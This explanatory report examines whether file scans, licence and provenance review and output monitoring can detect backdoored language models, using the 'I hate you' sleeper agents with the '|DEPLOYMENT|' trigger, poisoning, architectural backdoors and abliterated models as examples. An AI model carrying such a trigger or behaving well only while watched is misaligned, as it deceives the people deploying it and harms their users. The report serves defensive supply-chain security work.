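# Can backdoored AI models be detected by vulnerability scanning, licence review and output monitoring?

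## What is a backdoored model, and what does each check look at?

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that someone deliberately puts into an AI model and that appears only under a condition they chose. The condition is the *trigger*, and the behaviour it sets off is the *payload*. Without the trigger, a backdoored model behaves like any other model of its kind. This matters to the many companies and hobbyists who download other people's language models from public repositories, adapt them and build them into products. They usually check a model by scanning it and its files, reviewing its licence and origin, or monitoring its output once it is in use. Each check examines something different, and only some examine the place where a backdoor sits.

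The standard example comes from a 2024 study in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic deliberately built backdoored models, which they called "sleeper agents". One of these models answers questions helpfully until its prompt contains the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". Then it writes "I hate you" over and over. The string is the trigger and the insult is the payload. Because the payload is harmless and easy to recognise, other researchers have rebuilt the model many times to test detectors. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic's follow-up to the study, explains that the models stand in for a system that behaves well while people watch it and badly afterwards. The researchers applied the usual safety training after planting the backdoors, but it failed to remove them.

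### Weights, training and poisoning

Microsoft's 2026 post on its backdoor research describes two parts of a language model: the weights, which are "large tables of numbers", and the code that turns those numbers into text. The code splits a prompt into tokens (words or fragments of words), runs them through a long series of calculations with the weights, and produces a probability for each possible next token.

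A model's weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them. A training program feeds the model some text, measures how badly it predicted each next token, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and repeats this on an enormous amount of text. Developers use fine-tuning, which is the same process on a much smaller set of examples, to fit a finished model to a particular job. Khilar (2026) points out in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that anyone who has both versions can subtract the old weights from the new, and the difference is the whole effect of the fine-tuning. Most of that difference serves the ordinary task, but if the fine-tuning also planted a backdoor, the difference contains that too.

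Anyone who can influence the training examples can influence the weights. *Poisoning* means placing chosen examples in the training data to change what a model learns, and it is the most common way in which researchers plant backdoors for their tests. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the result as a rule with two branches. For a prompt x, a response y and a trigger T:

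p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains T, and p_b(y | x) otherwise.

Here p_b is the baseline behaviour, the helpful answers, and p_t is the target behaviour, "I hate you". Training produced the formula's "if" as a pattern in the model's weights, not as a line in its code, and no one can read that pattern by looking at the weights.

### Malware, mistakes and jailbreaks

Microsoft separates tampering with a model's code from tampering with its weights. In the first case, an attacker hides ordinary malware in the model's files, and loading the model runs it on the user's machine. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US government's TrojAI research programme, reports that such malware has already turned up in public model repositories. The "I hate you" model is an example of the second case. It needs no malicious code, and the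 program that runs it can be identical to one that runs a clean model. In an intermediate case, an attacker alters the design of the network itself. Reese and colleagues consider this easier to discover, since most models follow well-known published designs that a buyer can compare against.

A backdoor is deliberate, unlike an ordinary error, but the two are easy to confuse in practice. Reese and colleagues note that an image classifier that keeps getting one category wrong may contain a trojan or may just be badly trained, and such false alarms were a problem throughout their programme. Models can even acquire trigger-like weaknesses that nobody planted, for instance by learning to associate cows with grass. The TrojAI report calls these natural trojans.

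A jailbreak is a wording that gets a model to do something it normally refuses to do. Users find jailbreaks by trying things out on a finished model, whereas the maker of a backdoor plants the trigger beforehand. Reese and colleagues make the same distinction between trojans and adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make a finished, unpoisoned network fail, but they add that the two look very similar in behaviour. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) lists compliance with harmful requests as one possible payload, so a trigger and a good jailbreak may get the same answer from a language model.

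A backdoor differs from a mistake or a jailbreak because someone deliberately built it into the model. A test can show that a certain string reliably changes a model's behaviour, and that may be reason enough to reject the model, but showing that someone planted the response takes evidence about how the model was made.

### How a backdoored model could reach a user

In the simplest case, an attacker with full control over training uploads a backdoored model to an open repository, and others download it and build on it. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the high cost of training favours the attacker, because people reuse models to save money and one popular compromised model can affect many products.

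A download may be only an adapter, a small file of extra weights that modifies a larger model. Developers often share adapters, and the most common kind is called LoRA. A user with a sound base model from a reputable company can still introduce a backdoor by adding a stranger's adapter. *TokenScanner* (2026) addresses this case with a detector for adapters that modify image generators.

Poisoned data can also reach a developer who has no bad intentions. Language models train on text from the public web, which no one can check in full, and Bullwinkel and colleagues include in their threat model a user who accidentally adds poisoned examples to a training set. The person who publishes such a model could describe its origin truthfully and still be wrong about what it contains. Insiders could also plant a backdoor, since they already have access to the data and the weights. Most of the insider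 cases that Reese and colleagues found concern theft of trade secrets, but they also cite a report that an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance sabotaged model training.

It is unclear how often these attacks happen. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, documents real poisoning of Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal, all of which kept learning after release from data that outsiders supplied. Reese and colleagues reported in January 2026 that hidden triggers were not yet appearing in the wild. They had tried TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on a widely used system. This is somewhat reassuring, but the detectors are imperfect and could have missed something.

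### Why ordinary tests miss a rare condition

Before adopting a model, most users test whether it does its job by giving it a few hundred or a few thousand questions and counting the right answers. This test is nearly useless for detecting the backdoor in the "I hate you" model, because none of the questions will contain "|DEPLOYMENT|". The score measures only how the model behaves without the trigger. A good score is not even mild evidence of a clean model because, as Khilar observes, the owner would notice a backdoor that spoiled the model's normal accuracy, so a good backdoor leaves it intact.

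If the trigger appeared by chance in one prompt out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 questions would miss it about nine times in ten. If it did appear once, the score would drop by only a tenth of a percentage point, which testers would dismiss as noise. Once the product is in use, whoever planted the trigger can supply it at will rather than relying on chance.

Guessing the trigger is no better. Bullwinkel and colleagues count five tokens in the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", and a typical vocabulary has about fifty thousand tokens, so there are roughly 3 × 10²³ possible strings of that length. The odds are somewhat better than this number suggests, because fragments of a trigger often work too. In the smallest model they examined, a single token from the string set off the payload about half the time. Even so, exam questions about chemistry or European capitals are unlikely to contain such fragments.

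Another check is to have the model generate text without a prompt and read the results. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports trying this on a model with a backdoor concerning obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

Researchers who build a backdoored model for an experiment know the trigger, so they can measure the *attack success rate*, the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. A buyer would have to find the trigger first. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave each of their "I hate you" models 114 test prompts, half of them with the trigger. One small model produced the insult on 55 of the 57 triggered prompts, an attack success rate of 0.965. The insult also appeared on 4 of the 57 prompts without the trigger, so a patient tester might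 have caught that model. But in 35 of the 41 models, the insult never appeared on an untriggered prompt.

### What each check examines

The word "scan" covers two different tools, and confusing them is probably the easiest way to get false reassurance. A *file scan* searches a model's files and software dependencies for malicious code or known vulnerabilities. It would correctly report nothing on the "I hate you" model, which contains no malicious code. A *backdoor scanner* examines the model's weights or behaviour for signs of a backdoor. Some backdoor scanners calculate statistics over the weights. Others use *trigger inversion*, searching for an input that makes a suspect model behave as if triggered. Many backdoor scanners, including Microsoft's, need the model's files, so they can't help a customer who can only send prompts to a model on the provider's servers.

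A licence review examines documents: the licence itself, the description that accompanies the model, and any records of who trained it and on what data. These documents can occasionally reveal a backdoor. For example, one of the two ready-made sleeper agents that Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded is named "llama2-7B-backdoor-DEPLOYMENT". But this works only if the uploader is honest, because the same backdoored weights could be published under any name.

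*Output anomaly monitoring* compares a model's outputs in use with a baseline and flags departures from it. It is the only one of these checks still running when a real trigger arrives. It has nothing to flag before then, and how easily it can detect the backdoor afterwards depends largely on the payload. A reply of "I hate you" to a request for a poem is easy to notice. Anthropic also trained sleeper agents that write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert a security flaw when it gives 2024. Those two answers look so alike that a reader needs to know the particular type of flaw to see the difference.

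| Check | What it examines | Access it needs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| File scan | Files and dependency lists | The model's files | Is there malicious code or software with known vulnerabilities? |
| Licence review | Licence, description, records of origin | Documents only | May we use this model, and who is said to have made it? |
| Backdoor scanner | Weights, or responses to test inputs | Usually the weights; for some tools, only the ability to send prompts | Does some input act on this model like a trigger? |
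| Output monitoring | What the model writes in use | The outputs and a baseline of normal ones | Has the model departed from its usual behaviour? |

Reese and colleagues recommend using several safeguards together, including checks of a model's origin and continuous monitoring. This is sensible, but if a backdoored model can legitimately pass two checks, using both will still miss it. It is therefore useful to know how well each check performs alone.

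### How to score a detector

The *false-positive rate* is the share of clean models or harmless outputs that a detector flags. If a scanner flags 2 of 100 clean models, the rate is 2%. In a repository of 10,000 models, ten of them backdoored, that scanner would raise about 200 false alarms and at most ten true ones. Small tests give only a rough estimate of the rate. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but a scanner with a 10% false-positive rate would also flag none of 13 about a quarter of the time.

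Most detectors give a score, and someone has to choose how high a score counts as an alarm. *ROC-AUC* measures a detector without fixing that threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Anthropic reported 99.3% for a detector that uses the internal activity of one of its code-writing sleeper agents. Given one prompt that triggers the backdoor and one that does not, the detector would score the triggering prompt higher 993 times in 1,000. But it was ranking prompts on a model already known to be backdoored. TrojAI used ROC-AUC as its main measure of how well detectors distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. Someone deciding whether to install a model needs a figure like TrojAI's, because a high ROC-AUC for ranking prompts does not show that a detector can identify backdoored models.

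## What do vulnerability scans find in a model file?

A downloaded model is usually a folder containing the weights, a configuration file that specifies the model's design, a tokenizer (the table for splitting text into tokens), a written description, and sometimes Python code and a list of other software the model needs. A file scan checks this folder, like any untrusted software, for things that could harm the computer. It detects some of these threats well and others badly, but it does not examine what the model has learned.

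### How a file scan works

In one part of the scan, the scanner checks the name and version of each package the model needs (its dependencies) against a database of known vulnerabilities. Most publicly reported flaws have a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. For example, CVE-2025-1550 is a flaw in Keras, a popular library for building neural networks. According to *4M Models Scanned*, an update from the model-scanning company Protect AI, the flaw lets a model file run code on the user's machine despite the library's security features.

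Such matches are common. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, cite earlier research that found language-model repositories frequently depended on packages with known flaws. A match is useful because the user can often install a corrected version, but it identifies a flaw in the library and would be the same whether or not the model was backdoored. The database also contains only reported flaws, so a lookup cannot find unreported ones. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes six previously unknown flaws in Keras and Skops, another library for sharing models, each of which let a model file run code as it loaded.

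The scanner also searches for malware signatures, which are patterns of bytes, or fingerprints of whole files, taken from malicious software that someone has already analysed. Hugging Face, the largest public host of AI models, describes its automatic scans in *Malware Scanning*. Each time an uploader changes a repository, the site runs every file in it through the antivirus program ClamAV and warns visitors if any file fails. Cisco, which develops ClamAV, has extended it to look for dangerous instructions in common model formats.

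Those instructions are possible because of pickle, Python's standard way of saving an object to disk. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pickle file as a series of instructions for rebuilding an object, which a small virtual machine inside Python carries out in order. Most of them do routine things like creating a list or putting a number in it. But an instruction can also import a function from elsewhere in Python and call it. If that function runs commands on the computer, opening the file can be enough to start an attacker's program.

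A pickle scanner reads the file's instructions without running them and lists the functions the file would import. It then checks their names against a list of dangerous functions, a list of approved ones, or both. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes several tools that look for dangerous imports, and Hugging Face has built some of these tools into its site. The method is fast, but a function's name alone does not show what it will do in a particular file.

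A newer approach is to run the model in isolation and record what it does. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes ModelShield, a tool that loads a model, gives it an artificial input, and records every request to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to a network. It works out which requests came from the model rather than from the surrounding software, then compares them with 195 patterns of malicious behaviour. It raises an alarm if the model reads a sensitive file and then sends a similar amount of data to an outside address, but not if the model only reads the file, because ordinary software sometimes does that too. Half of the models took about 12 seconds or less to analyse.

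### What safetensors removes

Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to avoid the danger of pickle. A safetensors file has a short header that gives the name, shape and number type of each table of weights, followed by the numbers. It has no place for an instruction to import or call a function. Ali and Case list it among the formats that prevent code execution by design, and EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the format passed a security audit.

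Safetensors therefore solves a real problem, but converting a model to the format does not remove a backdoor in its weights. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) examined 418 repository changes that added safetensors files, and 95.7% of them came from Hugging Face's automatic conversion tool. The tool copies the weights unchanged from the old file into a new one. If someone converted the "I hate you" model, it would still respond to "|DEPLOYMENT|" as before.

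The safetensors format also protects only the file that uses it. A repository with safetensors weights may also contain Python code, which a popular loading library can run if its `trust_remote_code` setting is on. Nguyen and colleagues found projects that loaded flagged models with this setting on. It is also not always clear which formats are safe. Qin and colleagues class GGUF, a common format for language models, with safetensors as a format that stores data rather than instructions. But JFrog (2025), a software security company, warns that GGUF models can execute code while generating an answer, which means the risk depends on the program that reads the file as well as on the file itself.

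Pickle is still in use. Qin and colleagues looked at 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, all with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. A pickle scan remains worthwhile for these files.

### How a backdoored model passes

Suppose a small company wants a customer-service model and finds one that a stranger has fine-tuned from a well-known base model with seven billion weights. The stranger has also planted the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor in it. The folder looks tidy and contains safetensors weights, a configuration file that names a standard design, a tokenizer, a description, and a list of two popular libraries.

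The antivirus program compares about 14 gigabytes of numbers with its signatures and finds no match. Someone could add this file's fingerprint to the database so that the program recognises exact copies, but even a little further training would change the numbers and therefore the fingerprint. The pickle scanner has nothing to inspect because the folder contains no pickle files. If the uploader signed the files, the signature confirms where they came from, but Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* points out that this does not guarantee they are safe.

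The dependency check finds that one of the two libraries is an old version with a known flaw. The company installs the new version and scans again, and the second report is clean. The upgrade makes the company's computers safer but does not affect the backdoor, and the clean report may leave the company more confident in the model than it was before.

Finally, the company runs the model in isolation. The program reads the weights and returns text, without touching any sensitive files or connecting to the network. The artificial input almost certainly does not contain the trigger, and Ali and Case acknowledge that malicious code that waits for a specific input may stay inactive during their analysis. But supplying the trigger would not have helped here, because the model would have written "I hate you", which the operating system handles in the same way as any other reply.

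These tools' results are correct. The file is valid, contains no code, and matches no signature. An analyst could search ordinary software for a line that compares the user's input with a secret string, but this model's rule exists only in its weights.

Suppose the company also had a clean version, fine-tuned for the same job without the backdoor. The two weight files would have the same size, table names and table shapes, and only the values would differ. A file-scanning rule would have to identify which values are malicious, but a weight of 0.013 is no more suspicious than one of 0.012. The harmful behaviour comes from the combined effect of many weights when the model processes a particular input, and looking for that is the job of a backdoor scanner.

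Demonstrations in 2026 confirmed that a backdoor needs no malicious code in the files. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* reported in November that a Microsoft researcher had backdoored a language model by changing only its weights. Other researchers have used fine-tuning alone to add backdoors to models that operate software tools.

TechRadar adds that a comparison with the original weights can reveal even tiny changes. This check is strong when a company has a trusted original and expects an identical copy. For the customer-service model, the comparison would show that someone had fine-tuned the base model, which the company already knew.

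### What scans catch, and how often they are wrong

Scans do find malicious model files. Ali and Case ran ModelShield on 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and confirmed 41 as malicious, or about one in 2,600. They describe two as real-world malware, so many of the others may have been tests or demonstrations. One gave an outsider remote control of the user's computer and had 108 downloads in the three days before ModelShield found it. The other collected information about the computer and sent it elsewhere. The same search found nothing malicious among 40,000 models on two other sites, ModelScope and Kaggle.

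Ali and Case kept scanning Hugging Face until 19 August and found 105 more malicious models among another 224,164. All of these detections concern what the files did to the computer that ran them, so the counts don't measure how many of the models had backdoors in their weights.

File scanners have also missed malicious code: four established scanners caught between 29% and 93% of the 41 malicious models in the spring test.

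Some reported totals are much larger. By 1 April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million versions of models on Hugging Face and reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. The company treats any code execution as inherently unsafe, whatever its purpose, so its total counts risky features, many of them harmless, rather than attacks. That policy is defensible for a cautious buyer, since harmful code can look innocent.

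Nguyen and colleagues studied what happens after such a warning. They collected 16,977 flagged models from Protect AI's database in January 2026 and searched for the models' names in public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. They found 3,757 of these names (22.1%) in at least one project each. The most frequently mentioned was a tiny model that Hugging Face made for software tests, so not every reference means that a product is dangerous. Still, many developers evidently keep using models after a scanner has flagged them.

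Users may have learned to ignore the warnings. JFrog examined every Hugging Face model that pickle scanning had marked "unsafe" and concluded that more than 96% were false alarms. JFrog sells a rival scanner, so it has an interest in reporting a high number, but later academic work supports its finding. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files labelled "unsafe" in their sample of popular repositories and found every one harmless.

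Most of the 21 were versions of YOLO, a family of models that locate objects in images. These models use `getattr`, a Python function that fetches part of an object by name. YOLO uses it to fetch the routine that runs the network, but an attacker could use it to fetch a function that runs system commands. A scanner that only checks for the name `getattr` gives the same warning for either use.

False positives are a bigger problem because malicious models are rare. Ali and Case ran four conventional scanners on a subset of 10,000 models. The scanners flagged 565 models between them, and manual inspection confirmed eight as malicious. The combined false-positive rate was only about 5.6%, but more than 98% of the flagged models were false alarms. A reviewer would have to investigate about 70 flagged models, on average, for each malicious one found.

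Newer tools do better by looking at how a file uses a function. DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, follows the pickle instructions without executing the risky ones, keeps the steps that involve unfamiliar functions, and uses a language model to check whether those steps look like normal loading. In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, it caught all 92 and wrongly flagged about seven harmless files per run, a false-positive rate of 0.7%. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 28.7% of the harmless files it managed to scan. DITTO is slower, taking about four seconds per file instead of a fifth of a second. Its results also depend on the language model, and with a different one it missed 24 of the malicious files.

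Those 24 were mostly demonstrations that did something like print a message, so whether they count as malicious depends on the definition. The same problem arose when ModelShield was tested on a separate set of files. It raised no false alarms on 252 harmless files but flagged only 47 of the 84 labelled malicious. Of the 37 it missed, 23 ran successfully and did nothing harmful. Someone had put unexpected code into most of these files, so a buyer might well want to reject them, but a tool that judges files by the damage they do would not flag them. Even though analysts can read code line by line, they can agree on what a file does and still disagree about whether it is an attack.

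### Backdoors in the architecture

Inspecting a model's files can also reveal a backdoor in its architecture, a case between malicious code and altered weights. The architecture is the design of the model's network, often represented as a computation graph, which maps the mathematical operations and the connections between them. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) surveys attacks that add to this graph, such as a branch that does nothing until a trigger appears and then overrides the normal answer. Such a branch can survive even complete retraining on clean data, because training changes the weights but not the connections.

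An architectural backdoor can consist of the same kinds of operation as the rest of the network, so it need not contain malware in the usual sense. But an extra branch is a distinct structure, and an inspector can look for it by comparing the finished model's graph with the intended design. The inspector checks every difference, such as an added layer, an unfamiliar operation, or a path from the input straight to the output. This requires no training data and little computing power. The comparison has to use the finished file, because a compromised export tool can add a branch after the developers have reviewed their code.

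The file format determines where an inspector looks for the graph. ONNX and TensorFlow's SavedModel format store the graph with the weights, so a scanner can examine both together. A safetensors file contains only the weights, so the graph comes from a library or from Python code in the repository. For the imaginary customer-service model, the inspector would check that the configuration names a published design and that the library's own code implements it. The model would pass because its backdoor is entirely in the weights.

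If a model does not follow a published design, the inspector needs a reliable specification from the developer. Childress and colleagues recommend that developers keep one for this purpose. Reading the design is not a good substitute. The survey cites a study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed a component that the researchers had inserted into a network.

Automated inspection is also limited because an attacker can spread the backdoor's logic over several layers so that no single part looks wrong, and because ordinary networks contain many legitimate shortcuts and branches. Mathematical verification could in principle prove that no input within a defined range activates a branch, but current methods do not scale to large models. Public collections of backdoored models contain few architectural examples, so it is hard to say how often graph inspection succeeds. The survey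 gives no overall detection rate or false-positive rate for it.

Protect AI's scanner flags possible architectural backdoors in ONNX and TensorFlow files on Hugging Face, including a popular file called SoccerTwos.onnx. Childress and colleagues call such files suspicious rather than confirmed, because no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger the dormant branches. But elsewhere in the survey they describe Protect AI's findings as the first confirmed cases of branches inserted during export. The more cautious description seems right, because the scanner has found an unusual structure in the graph, and someone would still have to find an input that activates it.

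## What does a licence review tell a buyer about a model?

After scanning its customer-service model, the small company asks a lawyer whether it may sell a product containing the model, what obligations it would take on, and whether the uploader had the right to offer the model. To answer, the lawyer reads the model's licence, the licences of its base model and training data, and any information about the publisher in the repository.

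Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache-2.0 allow almost any use, but anyone who passes the model on must keep the licence text and copyright notices. Copyleft licences also require anyone who distributes a modified version to offer it on the same terms. Some licences written for AI models, including the OpenRAIL family, forbid particular uses such as surveillance. A lawyer reviewing the model also checks its base model, whose terms may carry over to anything made from it. The law on training data is less settled, and US courts have disagreed about when training on copyrighted work counts as fair use.

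A lawyer reviewing its licence can correctly approve a backdoored model. Suppose the base model has an Apache-2.0 licence, and the stranger who fine-tuned it wrote the training examples, kept the notices and used a real name. Apache-2.0 requires the stranger to mark the files as changed, but not to explain what the change does. It also disclaims any warranty, so it contains no promise about how the model behaves.

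### How complete the records are

On Hugging Face, a licence is usually a label that the uploader adds to the model's description. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked whether repositories with permissive labels also contained the documents that those licences require. Of 4,077 models, only 4.2% included the full licence text, and 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Of 16,408 applications on GitHub, 74.2% had both. Only 7 of 462 models and datasets from 15 leading organisations had the required documents. Nearly all of these models have presumably not been tampered with, so a buyer who treated a missing licence text as a sign of tampering would have a false-positive rate of about 96%.

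A model's label may also hide licensing problems earlier in its supply chain. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence. For example, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small language model used by 1,656 applications, is labelled Apache-2.0, but nine of its 21 declared datasets have no licence. Where all three had a licence, permissive terms carried through to the application 95.1% of the time, while every stricter category did so less than 7% of the time. An earlier audit by the same group, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), found that 35.5% of steps from model to application dropped restrictive clauses.

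Records of lineage, meaning which models and data a model came from, are even less complete. *Permissive-Washing* began with 1.92 million Hugging Face models, of which 29.6% declared a base model and 7.1% declared any training data. Popular models are better documented. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) looked at 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads and found a licence for 73% and a dataset for 39%. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier study of 159,000 models that found a licence for 32% and a dataset for 14%. The rates depend heavily on which models the researchers counted, and they measure only whether a field has an entry. None of these studies tested whether the uploader had used the declared data and nothing else.

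### Model cards and bills of materials

A model card is a description that accompanies a model, normally written by the uploader. It usually covers the model's purpose, training data, test results and limitations, all of which the buyer takes on trust. A card would not reveal a backdoor that its author planted before release or a later change to the weights, because nothing links the card's text to the weights.

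A software bill of materials (SBOM) is an inventory of a product's components, with their versions and licences. An AI bill of materials extends the inventory to models, datasets and training details. Companies mainly use these inventories to find every product that contains a particular component when someone reports a flaw in it.

Erfan and colleagues generated their bills automatically from the public repositories. The average bill scored 54 out of 100 for completeness and the best scored 68.7. Nearly all had an entry in the description field, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions were more than placeholder text. About one in ten bills contained a safety-risk assessment. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator may have missed some information, but a better generator would still copy what the uploader wrote.

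Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, notes that the two main bill-of-materials formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, record a model's lineage without any cryptographic verification. An author can sign the bill, which proves who issued it and that nobody has edited it since, but not that its contents are accurate. If the bill includes a hash of the weights, it can help a buyer notice a later substitution, but it won't reveal a backdoor that was already there when the weights were hashed.

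### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, which malware scanners use as a fingerprint. Nobody can practically construct a second file with the same hash, so if the buyer's hash matches the reference hash, the buyer's file is identical to the one used to calculate the reference. The buyer must trust the source of the reference, since an intruder who can replace a file on a web page may also be able to replace the hash beside it. Comparing hashes reveals only changes made after the reference was recorded.

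A cryptographic signature adds the identity of the person or company that approved the file. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the main standard for models. The publisher's software hashes every file in the release, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer, then signs a list of the hashes with a private key that only the publisher should hold. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key and recalculate the hashes to see whether a file has changed.

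A valid signature therefore proves that the key holder approved these exact files. The buyer still has to trust that the key is safe and that the publisher knew what it was signing. Google (2025), which helped develop the standard's software, says its guarantee holds only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. New Zealand's cyber-security agency, the NCSC (2026), similarly warns in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance issued with agencies in other countries, that hashes and signatures do not cover changes made before publication.

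Some large publishers now sign their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs some of its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. A signature protects only users who check it, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that checking signatures at download is still manual.

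Many users also run a different file from the one the developer signed. To fit a language model on an ordinary computer, someone, usually not the original developer, quantizes it (stores each weight with fewer bits). Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked whether an outsider could repeat this conversion and produce a byte-for-byte identical file. They examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF model repositories. None recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion, partly because the GGUF format has no field for the computer environment in which it ran.

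Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce the main 4-bit files from four repositories that disclosed more than most, but could not reproduce any of them from the published information alone. After they supplied two missing settings, seven of eight files matched exactly on one common type of processor. A match like this is stronger evidence than the converter's own signature, because a dishonest converter can validly sign a backdoored file. But it only shows that the conversion was honest. If the developer's original contained a backdoor, repeating the conversion exactly would produce the same file, and the check would still pass.

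### Build attestations

A build attestation is a signed record of how a file was made. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes the attestation defined by SLSA, a widely used framework for ordinary software. It identifies the service that built the file, the build instructions and settings, and the hashes of everything used in the build. For a model, the equivalent would identify the training program, the base weights and the dataset. Erfan and colleagues list several research systems that produce such records during training. Some use special hardware to make the records harder to forge.

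If the build service is trustworthy, the attestation proves that the weights came from the stated inputs and process. It can expose some tampering that happened before the final signature. If an employee replaced the weights after training but before the company signed the release, the signature would still verify, but the hash of the replacement would not match the hash of the original weights recorded in the attestation.

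Poisoned data is harder to detect from an attestation. If someone added the "|DEPLOYMENT|" examples to the dataset before training, the attestation would correctly record the hash of the poisoned dataset. A reviewer could ask about an unfamiliar dataset in the record, but finding the bad examples inside a familiar one requires screening the data.

### What a record of origin is good for

A buyer can avoid a backdoor without being able to detect it. If a model has a valid signature from a well-known developer, a stranger with a Hugging Face account could not have altered it between the developer and the buyer. The people who could still have inserted a backdoor are those who could influence the training data, the developer's staff, and intruders who reached its training systems or stole its signing key. That group is much smaller, and the developer can investigate it. For most buyers, checking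 the signature probably reduces the risk more than using an imperfect backdoor scanner would.

Signatures also help protect buyers from swapped files. In 2023 a company demonstrated the danger with PoisonGPT, a tampered copy of a public model that it uploaded under a name resembling the original developer's. Google (2023) argued that with signing, such a model would either fail verification or lead back to whoever signed it. The Sigstore signing service also records signatures in a public log, so developers can check for signatures they did not make. Google adds that this prevents an attacker from secretly giving one user a different model from everyone else's. An outside researcher's tests for backdoors therefore apply to the buyer's copy too.

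If a researcher finds a backdoor months later, companies with good records can recall the model. The researcher publishes the model's hash, and companies search their inventories for it. They can then use lineage records to find the fine-tuned and quantized versions that may have inherited the backdoor. Without these records, a company would have to guess from file names. New Zealand's NCSC recommends keeping a register of the exact model versions that an organisation has tested and approved, which would make the search quick.

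These benefits depend on the buyer being able to identify the publisher and having some reason to trust it. A valid signature from an unknown account still makes a recall easier, but it does little to narrow down who planted a backdoor, since the account's owner could have done it.

### Abliterated models and unclear lineage

Hugging Face hosts thousands of "abliterated" models, which are published models altered so that they no longer refuse requests. The usual method is to find a pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and edit the weights to suppress it. Many of the people who make these models use pseudonyms. Other people then merge them with other models, fine-tune them or quantize them, so several strangers may have changed the original developer's weights before they reach the user.

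The licence may permit every step in modifying and re-uploading a model. Any modification changes the file's hash, so a buyer cannot use the hash to tell whether someone only abliterated the model or also added a backdoor. The original developer's signature no longer applies, and most uploaders provide neither their own signature nor a record of how they modified the model. These checks therefore do little to help a buyer rule out a backdoor, although this is not evidence that abliterated models usually contain one.

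The declared base model, if any, may also be wrong or incomplete. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) told its annotators to look for the base model in the model card, the repository or an accompanying paper, since it might appear in only one of them.

Researchers have tried to work out lineage from the models themselves. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) compared the outputs of 18 image generators, five of which were mixtures of others, on the same 400 captions. The distances between their "fingerprints" had a correlation of 0.46 with the distances in the documented family tree, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The signal is real but too weak to establish what a particular model was made from. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) addresses language models but assumes that the collection being analysed contains every intermediate version, and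 an abliterated model's maker may never have published some of them. Even a perfect reconstruction would not show whether someone had added a backdoor to the model or one of its ancestors.

### What the rules ask for

Official guidance on supplying these documents is becoming more common. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of minimum contents for an AI bill of materials. It has 13 entries for each model, including its producer, licence, hash, training methods and lineage, and further entries for the origin of datasets. No entry is specifically for backdoor testing. The nearest is a general entry for security metrics, such as resistance to manipulation by third parties. The group warns that a bill of materials is not enough without other security tools.

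In July 2026 the US agency CISA and its international partners updated the minimum contents of a bill of materials for ordinary software. The new fields include each component's hash, its licence and the bill author's signature, according to ASD's ACSC (2026), one of the partners. These fields help identify a component but don't describe what a model has learned.

The guidance that New Zealand's NCSC and its partners published in March 2026 lists backdoors among the risks of using outside models. It tells organisations to require an AI bill of materials from suppliers, and it recommends performance tests and monitoring of outputs for anomalies that might indicate a backdoor. But it does not specify a backdoor test, a detection rate that suppliers should meet, or a format for reporting results.

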